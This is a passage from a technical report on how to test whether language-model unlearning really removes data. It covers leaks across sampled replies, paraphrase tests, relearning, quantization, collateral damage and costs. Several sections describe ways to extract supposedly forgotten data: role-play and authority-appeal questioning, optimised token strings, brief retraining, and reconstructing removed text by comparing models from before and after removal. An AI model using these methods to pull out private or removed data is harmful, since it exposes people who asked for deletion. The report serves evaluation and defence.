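where $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the removed answer reply $j$ reveals. The table gives their results for a model with 1 billion parameters and TOFU's forgotten authors. A reply scores 1 if it implies the correct answer and 0 if it does not.

| Model | 1 reply | Worst of 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
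| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the second row weakens that conclusion. The retrained model was not trained on the authors in the forget set, yet with 128 tries it gave an acceptable answer to 62% of the questions. NPO closed about half of the gap between the original model and the retrained model, so it still fails, but by less than the figure of 0.745 suggests. RULE, which keeps adding the model's leaking answers to the forget set, scores far below the retrained model, so it also suppresses answers that a model could guess.

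The same thing happens with real text. MUSE includes a question about which bus route replaces route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The model retrained without the article also gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 replies. If a model doesn't reveal the answer when asked directly, this shows only that the answer is not its most likely response to that wording. A leak among many replies is weak evidence that the data remains without the same number of replies from the retrained model for comparison.

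### Paraphrased and indirect questions

An unlearning method can stop a model from giving a fact in response to one form of question but not another. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark that tests for this on real knowledge from pretraining. It covers four topics, including the *Challenger* disaster and the Salem witch trials, with 25 facts per topic.

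For every fact, SUITE has a direct question that names the topic, such as "How many seconds after liftoff did the *Challenger* break apart?" A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" An indirect question leaves out the name and requires an extra step, such as "How far into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?" Each question comes in 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it.

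The table shows the share of *Challenger* facts that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model still knew after training with direct questions only.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% |

The columns for tests other than direct questions show that RMU mostly blocked one way of getting the facts out of the model. It seems to have removed nearly all of them only if we look at direct questions alone.

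Better training data helped some methods much more than others. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions and a more varied retain set to the training data, the share of facts still recoverable through at least one type of question fell from 96% to 12% for NPO but stayed at 100% for RMU. But reverse questions are a weaker test once a developer has trained on them, even if they are reworded. SUITE therefore keeps its indirect questions out of training, and an outside evaluator would also want some question types that the developer has not seen.

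A pass shows that the model does not reveal the fact in any of the ways the evaluator thought to test, but not that the influence of particular documents is gone. SUITE has no retrained model for comparison. It aims for a model that reveals none of the 25 facts, whereas a model trained without one newspaper's coverage of the disaster would still reveal some of them.

### Determined questioning

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, simulated users who keep trying after a refusal. Microsoft Research summarised it on November 30, 2026, in a blog post titled *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and compared six unlearning methods. Two of them, SPUL and ICUL, steer the model through its input without changing its parameters.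 Their forget quality, TOFU's score for how closely a model resembles the retrained reference, fell almost to zero on the larger forget sets, so the researchers continued with only the other four.

For those four, a second language model prompted each edited model with 40 questions about two authors targeted for unlearning. It used eight prompt styles, including role-play and appeals to authority, and rewrote prompts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as recovery.

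| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also trains the model on plausible false answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

A model could therefore have a nearly perfect forget-quality score and a recovery rate only 13 points below an unedited model's. The method with the best score also did not have the lowest recovery rate.

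But the recovery rates probably overstate how much the models still knew. Gupta and colleagues did not question a retrained model, so nobody knows how often a model that had never seen the authors it was asked about would be counted as remembering them. Their main example is a SimNPO model that correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an answer a model could guess from the surname. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a lucky guess, as sampling 128 replies does.

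The judge also made mistakes. A SimNPO model said the same author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, and the judge scored the reply 0.739, although the parents in TOFU are a florist and a game developer. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. Other replies are hard to explain as guesses. An AltPO model correctly named the Prix Goncourt as the prize Al-Kuwaiti won in TOFU, and an NPO model repeated a long sentence about another author word for word. Some of the knowledge clearly remained, but we can't tell from the study how much.

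Plain questions in seven other languages recovered very little, with 2.95% of 1,116 replies counting as leaks. The researchers scored these replies by word overlap, not with the judge, so the figure is not directly comparable with the others.

Peleg and colleagues got a very different result when they used hostile prompts. Across five methods, role-play, translation and similar tricks raised the share of recoverable facts by at most two percentage points. Their models had been trained on varied questions, and a fact already counted as known if any of some 45 ordinary variants revealed it, which left fewer facts for hostile prompts to reveal. They also did not use a second model to revise the prompts after each failure. Thorough ordinary questioning may reveal much of what hostile questioning does, but one study on four topics is not enough evidence to rely on.

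A failed test can mislead too if the prompt supplies the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks in which a program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model answer better. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. Identifying the right option in 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle encode those answers. To test this, the researchers trained a copy of a small model on the test questions and optimised a string on that copy. Placing the string before the same questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although the original model had learned nothing new.

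Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how much information their prompts could inject. This risk is much lower with ordinary-language prompts written by a model that does not know the answers, like those in the Microsoft study. A pass means only that the attempts made did not recover the data, so the report should state how many there were and who or what made them.

### Relearning

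Someone who can download a model can also train it further. A relearning test trains the model briefly and checks whether it regains the removed knowledge faster than a model without that knowledge would learn it. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU had lowered accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. After training on five samples from the retain set, the model scored 62.4%. Five samples from outside the forget set could hardly have taught it the subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the parameters.

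When the training data does include forget text, testers need a reference to allow for ordinary learning, as in the test of SHRED. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses as its reference a model trained on data from which a strict filter had removed most of the unwanted material. A model edited with RMU returned to its original performance within 50 training steps, or 13 million tokens of forget text. The filtered model needed about seven times as much training to reach that level, at 350 steps and 92 million tokens.

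Unlearned models relearn the removed data faster than models that never saw it, and this head start seems to grow with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover when the relevant tokens were filtered out before pretraining as it did after RMU, and the difference was smaller in smaller models. If the trend continues to the sizes that companies deploy, relearning tests on small models will overstate how durable post-hoc removal is in deployed ones.

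A model can relearn forgotten information from training data about other subjects. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) unlearned ten TOFU authors, then tried to bring back their full names. One training set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. A second asked for full names in the same form as the target questions, but only for authors the model was supposed to remember.

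Training on the second set brought the names back more effectively, even though that set never mentioned them. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered nothing, while the second restored names within a few updates. The researchers conclude that a sentence's form matters more than its topic. Unlearning had apparently suppressed a type of answer, and training on that type of answer brought the names back. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that paraphrasing the forget set into varied forms before unlearning made this recovery much less likely. Natural web text is already more varied than TOFU, so the recovery may be weaker there, except on templated pages.

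A model may pass a relearning test because the test is too weak. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), training with one common optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) recovered nothing from any edited model, and training with another ruined all of them. Neither result shows whether the models still held the knowledge.

A model can also pass a relearning test because it is broken. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models unlearned with two versions of RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. Conversely, a model that never learned the data can fail the test if the relearning data helps it guess. Feng and colleagues trained a model that had never seen TOFU on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy improved on questions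 about the others, evidently because the invented authors share common patterns.

Passing a relearning test is convincing only if the same training restores the knowledge in a model where it is known to be only suppressed, the edited model still works, and a reference model retrained without the data learns the knowledge at about the same speed as the edited model. A pass then shows that the edited parameters give little head start in relearning the knowledge from that kind of training data.

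### Compressing the weights

Quantization stores each of a model's parameters, also called weights, with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It can undo unlearning without any further training. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the usual explanation. With $N$ bits, the spacing between the values a weight $W$ can take is

$$s = \frac{\max |W|}{2^{N-1}}$$

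If the largest weight is 0.8, the spacing between rounded values is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.32 to 0.33. With 4 bits, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears, but with 8 bits they round to different values and roughly the same change remains.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. Small changes normally survive on average because, across millions of weights, some always lie close enough to a rounding boundary to jump a full step. They trace much of the problem to an earlier rounding, during unlearning. Several public unlearning programs store weights in a 16-bit format and round to the nearest value after each update, so an update smaller than half the gap between neighboring values has no effect.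 The gap is wider for larger weights, so mostly weights near zero move. They found that 83% to 95% of the weights never changed in two widely used programs. Some 4-bit formats then erase the changes near zero, where nearly all the unlearning took place.

They tested this with NPO on the news half of MUSE. After compression to a 4-bit format, the unlearned model's word-for-word recall of the articles it was meant to forget was 30.2 out of 100. When they changed only the rounding during unlearning, so that values rounded up or down at random with the nearer value more likely, recall after compression was 0.09. Those models had forgotten more than a retrained one would, so they repeated the test with unlearning stopped earlier. Compression then raised recall by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points with random rounding.

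How much forgotten text compression restores depends heavily on the compression method. Some widely used 4-bit settings restored almost none. Even where models could recall the wording again, the score on questions about the forgotten articles fell only from 49.4 to 48.4. Results can also depend on the hardware. OpenUnlearning, the framework by Dorna and colleagues, stores weights less precisely on a single graphics card than in its usual multi-card setup, so two laboratories could run the same method with the same settings and disagree about whether it withstands compression.

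Some unlearning methods withstand compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports that the forgetting achieved by its method, which alters the model's internal representations, largely survived both 4-bit and 8-bit compression, although 4-bit compression somewhat reduced general ability. Passing this check applies only to the formats tested and doesn't show that the data is gone from the uncompressed model. The check is still worth running because people who download an open model may routinely compress it.

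### Damage elsewhere

The forget set is finite, so an evaluator can at least list its facts and ask about each in many ways, but no list covers everything else the model should keep. Peleg and colleagues call this an asymmetric generalisation problem. Forgetting has to hold for every wording of a few facts, while retention has to hold for an open-ended range of other facts and abilities.

SUITE samples questions at increasing distances from the information to be forgotten. For the *Challenger* disaster, it has 16 tiers of questions, which start with other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, and continue through the *Columbia* disaster to other accidents. It adds questions that share only the form of a forget question (how many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish?) and questions that share only a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep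 in the Pacific.

Accuracy fell most in the nearest tier. After RMU, trained only on direct questions, accuracy on other facts about the shuttle fell from 44% to 0%, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 86% to 84%. The name itself apparently triggered the effect, which occurred with every capitalised "Challenger" but not with the word in lower case.

Broad exams miss this damage. When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics one after another with gradient difference, accuracy on the nearest tier fell from 44.0% to 17.3%, but the MMLU score only fell from 58.0 to 57.2. Their own method, JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse politely, did best. It cut the share of recoverable facts from 95% to 3% and left accuracy on the nearest tier at 38.7%. Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable, since some neighbouring questions may depend on the removed facts.

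*PreUnlearn* measures how far the damage from unlearning spreads through natural text. It groups Wikipedia passages into ten topics and draws ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. It unlearns each of the 100 sets separately, then measures perplexity, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, on all of the text. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity rose by a factor of 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 on passages about other topics. Damage declined with distance from the forget set for all three methods and both models tested. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, caused much less damage, but they also had much less effect on the forget sets, where perplexity rose by a factor of 1.65 at most.

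A quiz based on the same passages showed smaller losses. In the gradient ascent test, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set (from 61.4% to 52.1%), 3.6 points on questions about the same topic, and 2.9 points on questions about other topics. The model assigned a much lower probability to the passages' wording but still answered just over half of the forget-set questions correctly.

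The lack of a retrained model for comparison matters less here than in the other checks. Leaving 50 passages out of pretraining would hardly affect a model's knowledge of unrelated subjects, so any sizeable change on those subjects is damage from unlearning. Changes on closely related topics are harder to judge, because a retrained model might also know slightly less about them.

Developers may be able to predict some of the damage from the texts alone. *PreUnlearn* also trained simple statistical models to do this, using features such as how similar the forget set is to the text at risk. For gradient ascent on the Llama model, one of these models explained 79% of the variation in damage across topics left out of its training, and 71% on a final topic held back as a separate test. Such predictions could help a developer choose where to look, but neither they nor a pass on any fixed list of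 retain questions can certify that nothing else broke.

### Sampling a large forget set

With 40 questions about two authors, an evaluator can test everything. With a million removed documents, only a sample is practical. Suppose 1% of the documents, or 10,000, remain recoverable, and that a probe always detects a recoverable document. The chance that $n$ random probes all miss is $0.99^n$. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the evaluator needs

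$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

so 299 probes are enough. The number would be almost the same for a billion documents, because it depends on the share that remains and hardly at all on the total.

| Documents still recoverable, out of a million | Random probes for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 299 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 2,995 |
| 100 (0.01%) | 29,956 |

A company that claims to have removed a million articles could honestly report that 299 probes recovered none of them, even if nearly 10,000 were still recoverable.

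Real probes are also less reliable than the calculation assumes. If a probe detects a recoverable document only half of the time, the evaluator needs about 598 documents instead of 299. Thorough probing also requires many replies, about 1.7 million for 299 documents if the evaluator asks about one fact per document in 45 wordings and samples 128 replies to each. Relearning and compression are easier to scale because one training run or one conversion covers the whole sample, although the evaluator still has to question the model afterwards.

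Guessing makes the task even harder. Suppose a retrained model appears to remember 5% of the documents through correct guesses, and the edited model appears to remember 6%. The evaluator then can't conclude anything from a single hit and has to detect a difference of one percentage point between the two rates. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 6,400 probes of each model. Testing both models on the same documents would reduce this number somewhat.

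Random sampling can easily miss heavily copied documents, which matter most because models memorize them more readily. In the Hubble models, a passage that appeared once left hardly any trace, while one that appeared 64 times or more was easy to detect in the larger model. Suppose 1,000 of the million documents have that many copies in the corpus and 100 of those remain recoverable. A random sample of 300 documents has only a 3% chance of including any of the 100. If the evaluator instead draws 30 documents from the heavily copied group, the chance is about 96%.

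In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the forget set into groups that are likely to behave differently and samples each one separately. One obvious approach is to group items by how many copies the training corpus contains, including near-copies, but counting them requires access to the corpus. It might also be useful to group items by type of text, prominence of subject and position in the training order. To estimate the overall share of the data that remains, the evaluator has to weight each group's result by the group's size.

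Stratification can also help measure collateral damage, but the evaluator has no complete list to sample from in that case. A few hundred random web pages would probably include no near neighbours of a given news story, so the evaluator has to seek them out, as SUITE does. A forget set of a million articles would have millions of neighbours to choose from.

### What two published models reveal

Even perfect removal can expose the removed text to someone with access to the model from both before and after the removal. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) show this for exact unlearning in *Breaking the Gold Standard*. They fine-tuned a base model on a full dataset, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on all but a tenth of the data. In their attack, someone with the first half of a removed passage uses both models' token probabilities to try to reconstruct the second half.

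The attack favours words that became less probable after the removal. Suppose the old model gives two candidates for the next word probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, while the new model gives them 0.2 and 0.3. The first word has only a small lead in the old model, but its probability halved after the passage was removed from the training data, which suggests that the passage contained it. The attack extrapolates from the new model through the old one, which gives the first word a much larger lead.

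On MUSE, using the small Phi-1.5 model, Wu and colleagues recovered 0.4% of the passages exactly from the new model alone, 10.1% from the old model alone, and 22.4% from the two together. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using both models raised the rate less, from 38.4% with the old model alone to 43.8%. These models had learned the texts in fine-tuning, and each pair shared a base model, so the two models differed in little except the removed data. Two complete pretraining runs also differ by chance, which would probably make the effect of the removed data harder to detect.

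The risk is greatest for open models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It also affects benchmarks, which have to publish both the original model and a retrained reference for outsiders to check the results. Publishing both does little harm if the forget set is text anyone can already read, but it would be a serious problem for private records or data that people had asked to have removed.

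## Applying existing methods to large forget sets

The largest forget sets in the standard benchmarks have about 3 million tokens, while one publisher's archive could hold 100 million. Running a post-hoc method on a set that large takes many more model updates. Whether the model still works well afterward depends largely on the method's loss function, the quantity that training minimizes.

### Five loss functions

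Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ the continuation to remove, with $|y|$ tokens. Given $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the original model assigns it $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. $\mathbb{E}_f$ and $\mathbb{E}_r$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

Gradient ascent minimises the log-probability of the forget text, which ordinary training would maximise:

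$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

NPO uses the ratio between the text's current probability and its original one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_f\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter $\beta$ determines how soon the method weakens its updates. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.1 in MUSE.

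SimNPO drops the original model and divides by the length of the text:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_f\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The larger the margin $\gamma$, the less probable the text has to become before the method eases off.

UNDIAL works on one token at a time. At each position $t$, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Let $z_t$ be the original model's logits and $e_{y_t}$ a vector with a 1 for the memorised token and zeros elsewhere. UNDIAL subtracts a fixed amount $\kappa$ from the memorised token's logit and trains the model to match the result:

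$$q_t = \text{softmax}(z_t - \kappa\, e_{y_t}), \qquad L_{\text{UNDIAL}} = -\mathbb{E}_f\left[\sum_t \sum_v q_t(v) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. If the memorised token had a probability of 0.9 and $\kappa$ is 3, its target probability is 0.31.

RMU acts inside the network. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the vector of intermediate values that a chosen layer computes for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ the same vector in the original model:

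$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and double bars denote vector length. The vector $u$ points in a random direction fixed throughout the run, and $c$ sets its length. The first term pushes the values for forget text towards this meaningless vector. The second term, with weight $\alpha$, keeps the values for retain text where they were.

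RMU's loss already includes a retain term. Engineers often add one to the other losses. The added term is either the ordinary training loss on retain text or the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original models' predictions on that text.

### Why gradient ascent destroys the model

The gradient ascent loss is the logarithm of a passage's probability, so it has no lower limit. Each time the probability halves, the loss falls by another 0.69, however improbable the passage already is.

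The updates also get stronger as the method succeeds. For a single token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p$. A well-memorised token with $p = 0.99$ gets a push of only 0.01, but once its probability has dropped to 0.01, the push is 0.99. Ordinary training has the same factor, but it shrinks towards zero as the model learns. The same parameters produce all other text, so the growing push damages that text too. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) reports that after gradient ascent on TOFU, a 13-billion-parameter model answered a question about an invented author by repeating the word "story" hundreds of times.

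NPO multiplies the gradient ascent update by a weight. With $\rho = \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_0)$, the change in a passage's log-probability since unlearning began,

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_f\left[2\,\sigma(\beta\rho)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

At the start, $\rho$ is 0 and the weight is 1, so NPO's first step is the same as gradient ascent's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.54 at $\rho = -10$ and 0.013 at $\rho = -50$. The loss can't fall below zero.

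*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) points out that how much forgetting this allows depends on the length of the passage. At $\rho = -50$, the average token has kept about 8% of its original probability in a 20-token answer, but about 90% in a 500-token article. NPO would nearly stop unlearning the article while most of its wording was still probable. SimNPO avoids this by dividing by length, which matters more for web pages than for TOFU's short answers.

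The weighting slows the collapse but does not prevent it. Dong and colleagues ran gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL on the news half of MUSE for about 175 steps and tracked how far each model's predictions were from those of the retrained reference. With NPO, the distance on the forget set stayed flat at first, then shrank briefly before the model collapsed, so an engineer would have had to stop at almost exactly the right step. UNDIAL settled at a stable distance because its loss is lowest when the model matches a fixed target.

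Dong and colleagues also tested the methods on natural pretraining data, using 15,000 passages of 200 tokens each (about 3 million tokens) from the Pile, the open corpus used to train GPT-Neo. Earlier work had shown that GPT-Neo models could reproduce these passages. The table shows how a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model changed as the researchers increased each method's strength, though the strength settings are not comparable between methods. Overlap is the share of three-token runs in the model's continuations that also occur in the original text, and MAUVE measures how closely the model's writing on other topics resembles human writing.

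| Method and strength | Overlap with forget text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| Gradient ascent, 1 | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| NPO, 1 | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| NPO, 2 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL, 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL, 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

At an overlap of about 0.11, NPO and UNDIAL did equally well. Beyond that point, NPO ruined the model. UNDIAL did not, but its text became much less fluent, with perplexity rising from 17 to about 65. The experiment had no retrained model to show how much overlap should remain. A stable method can also be imprecise. In CleanSlate, UNDIAL removed most of the requested recitations but also most of those from works nobody had asked to remove.

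### What a large removal costs

The following estimate is this report's own calculation. Unlearning, like pretraining, takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the forget set is a share $f$ of the corpus, and a method makes $k$ passes over it with $m$ retain tokens for every forget token, the cost as a share of pretraining is

$$k f (1 + m)$$

If the forget set is 1% of the corpus and the retain sample is the same size, one pass over both takes 2% of the compute used for pretraining, and ten passes take 20%. The table applies this calculation to a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, with ten passes per removal, a retain sample as large as the forget set, and the same chip speed and price as the earlier retraining estimates.

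| Job | Tokens processed | Share of pretraining | A100 time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's largest forget set | 800,000 | 0.000005% | 3.5 minutes | $0.12 |
| Publisher with 100,000 articles | 2 billion | 0.013% | 150 hours | $300 |
| 1% of the corpus | 3 trillion | 20% | 220,000 hours | $440,000 |
| Retraining without that 1% | 14.85 trillion | 99% | 1.1 million hours | $2.2 million |

Unlearning would actually take somewhat more compute than this. NPO uses the original model's predictions on the forget text, and a KL retain term uses them on the retain text. Recomputing both at every pass can add up to a third to the compute. Di Gennaro and colleagues measured between 305 and 983 seconds for six standard methods on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter model. This is consistent with the estimate of several minutes, though they used a newer, faster chip, the H100.

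Compute is therefore not a serious obstacle to removing one publisher's archive. It becomes one when removals add up to a noticeable share of the corpus, and reaching 1% of 15 trillion tokens would take 1,500 such archives. Retraining uses a share $1 - f$ of the original run's compute, so it takes less compute than ten passes of unlearning once the forget set exceeds about 4.8% of the corpus.

Tuning could take more compute than the removal itself. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning attempts when they compared methods on TOFU. With a forget set of 1% of the corpus, 27 full attempts would take more compute than five pretraining runs. A developer would have to tune on a small sample and hope that the settings also work on the full forget set.

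Stopping early would also save money. Di Gennaro and colleagues designed margin self-correction (MASC), which determines during training when to stop. At each position in the forget text, it compares the logit of the original token with those of the few most likely alternatives. It pushes the original token down only where that token still dominates, and stops once the share of such positions falls to a chosen threshold.

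The rule also limits word-for-word recitation. If at least 80% of the tokens in a 50-token passage have a probability of 0.5 or less, the probability of the whole passage is at most $0.5^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. The rule sets no such limit for paraphrases.

MASC took 88 seconds on TOFU. On the book half of MUSE, it took 65 seconds, while the other methods took between 290 and 2,648. It scored close to the retrained model on knowledge of the forget books (30.9 against 30.3) and lower on retained knowledge (65.3 against 68.7). On the news half, it was again the fastest, but it cut the retained knowledge score from 54.9 to 23.1, while the retrained model scored 55.3. MASC checks only 8 to 16 forget passages to decide when to stop. With a million documents, a random sample of 16 would have an 85% chance of missing a problem that affected 1% of them.

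### Larger forget sets and repeated requests

MUSE was the first of the standard benchmarks to test larger forget sets directly. In 2024, Lee and colleagues added BBC articles to its news half, increasing the forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. They tested gradient ascent, NPO and versions of both with a retain term at four sizes. The models' knowledge of the retained articles declined as the forget set grew. They also split the 3.3 million tokens into four requests and processed them one after another. Retained knowledge again fell sharply as the requests accumulated.

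The number of updates may explain much of this. With a fixed batch size, one pass over four times as much text takes four times as many steps, and gradient ascent and NPO get worse the longer they run. The experiment does not separate the effect of more steps from that of more varied text.

Dong and colleagues repeated both tests with UNDIAL, which retained much more knowledge than the other methods. After four requests, its score for retained knowledge was still above 0.4, while every variant of gradient ascent and NPO had dropped close to zero. But Dong and colleagues took the other methods' results from the MUSE paper instead of rerunning them. They also trained UNDIAL with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added parameters, so some of UNDIAL's stability may come from this restriction. Both tests measure what the model kept, so they provide little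 evidence about whether it forgot the articles equally well at every forget set size.

A company that receives requests for years would face far more than four rounds. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested up to 300 in a row. They generated 600 short texts containing personal information, imitation copyrighted material and harmful claims such as rumours, and randomly split them into a forget set and a retain set. They fine-tuned one model on all the texts and a reference model on only the retain set.

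Their scores measure how closely the edited model matches the reference. Let $F$ be the geometric mean of three measures of how well the edited model reproduces the forget texts, and $F_{\text{ref}}$ the same figure for the reference. The forgetting score is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right|\right)$$

A model scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it has forgotten so much that it can no longer produce any of the text. The retention score applies the same formula to the retain texts. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with the forgetting score first in each pair. The reference model scored 66.0 on MMLU.

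| Method | After 60 requests | After 300 requests | MMLU after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 24.4 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 58.4 |
| NPO with KL retain term | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 61.2 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 65.6 |

Gradient ascent had destroyed the model by the 60th request. The larger Qwen3-14B still scored 0.62 and 0.68 after 60 requests, but zero after 180. On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent with ordinary retain training scored 0.01 on both measures after 60 requests but recovered to 0.55 and 0.48 after 300, perhaps because the retain training gradually repaired the model.

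Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to overlap between requests. Biographies of different people share phrases such as "was born in". Each removal further lowers the probability of the shared words, until the model can hardly use them.

Xu and colleagues' method, FIT, first skips passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless skipping them would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. It then chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning method depending on how strongly the loss reacts to the text, and updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. The choice of method contributed most, since removing it lowered the scores after 300 requests to 0.14 and 0.07, while removing the filter for similar passages lowered them only to 0.66 and 0.63.

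These 300 requests are drawn from 600 short texts and each probably covers a single text, so the whole sequence contains less material than one news site publishes in a week. The filter would also make it harder for a company to claim it had removed everything it was asked to, because some of the requested text never goes through unlearning.

### Frequent facts are harder to remove

A large forget set mixes text that the model saw once with text that it saw thousands of times. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether this difference affects unlearning. They trained four small GPT-2 models (20 million to 210 million parameters) on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the others. The researchers then used question-answer pairs to remove single details,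 such as each person's employer.

In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced answer accuracy to below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies. But when the model had to fill in a missing detail from the beginning of a biography, it retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy on the frequent biographies than on the rare ones. SimNPO showed a similar pattern. Training the model to answer "I don't know" left biography completion accuracy above 98% for both groups, so it had changed only the model's replies to questions.

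Krishnan and colleagues found the same effect with natural data in OLMo-7B. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital occurred within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, the model's pretraining corpus. They then tried to remove either 100 frequent or 100 rare facts of each of three kinds: capitals, book authors, and mixed facts from Wikipedia. The typical frequent fact occurred at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one.

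When unlearning reduced general ability by the same amount, the model answered reworded questions about frequent facts correctly more often than those about rare ones. In some cases, it stopped giving a frequent fact in its answers but still classified the fact as true with almost as much confidence as before.

Some of this resistance may be appropriate, since a model retrained without the forget set would still learn facts that many other sources state. Krishnan and colleagues were trying to remove the facts themselves, so their results do not show how much a retrained model would still know. But the forget set might contain nearly every copy of a song or a private address, and the same resistance would then be a failure.

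A developer who uses one setting for an entire archive could therefore damage the model's knowledge of rare items while leaving frequent ones largely intact. Grouping the documents by frequency and tuning the setting for each group might help, but this requires counting copies in the corpus, and nobody has tested it on a forget set of millions of documents. Even the heavily repeated texts in Hubble, which were the easiest to identify, were hard to remove without damaging their near neighbours.

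### Larger models

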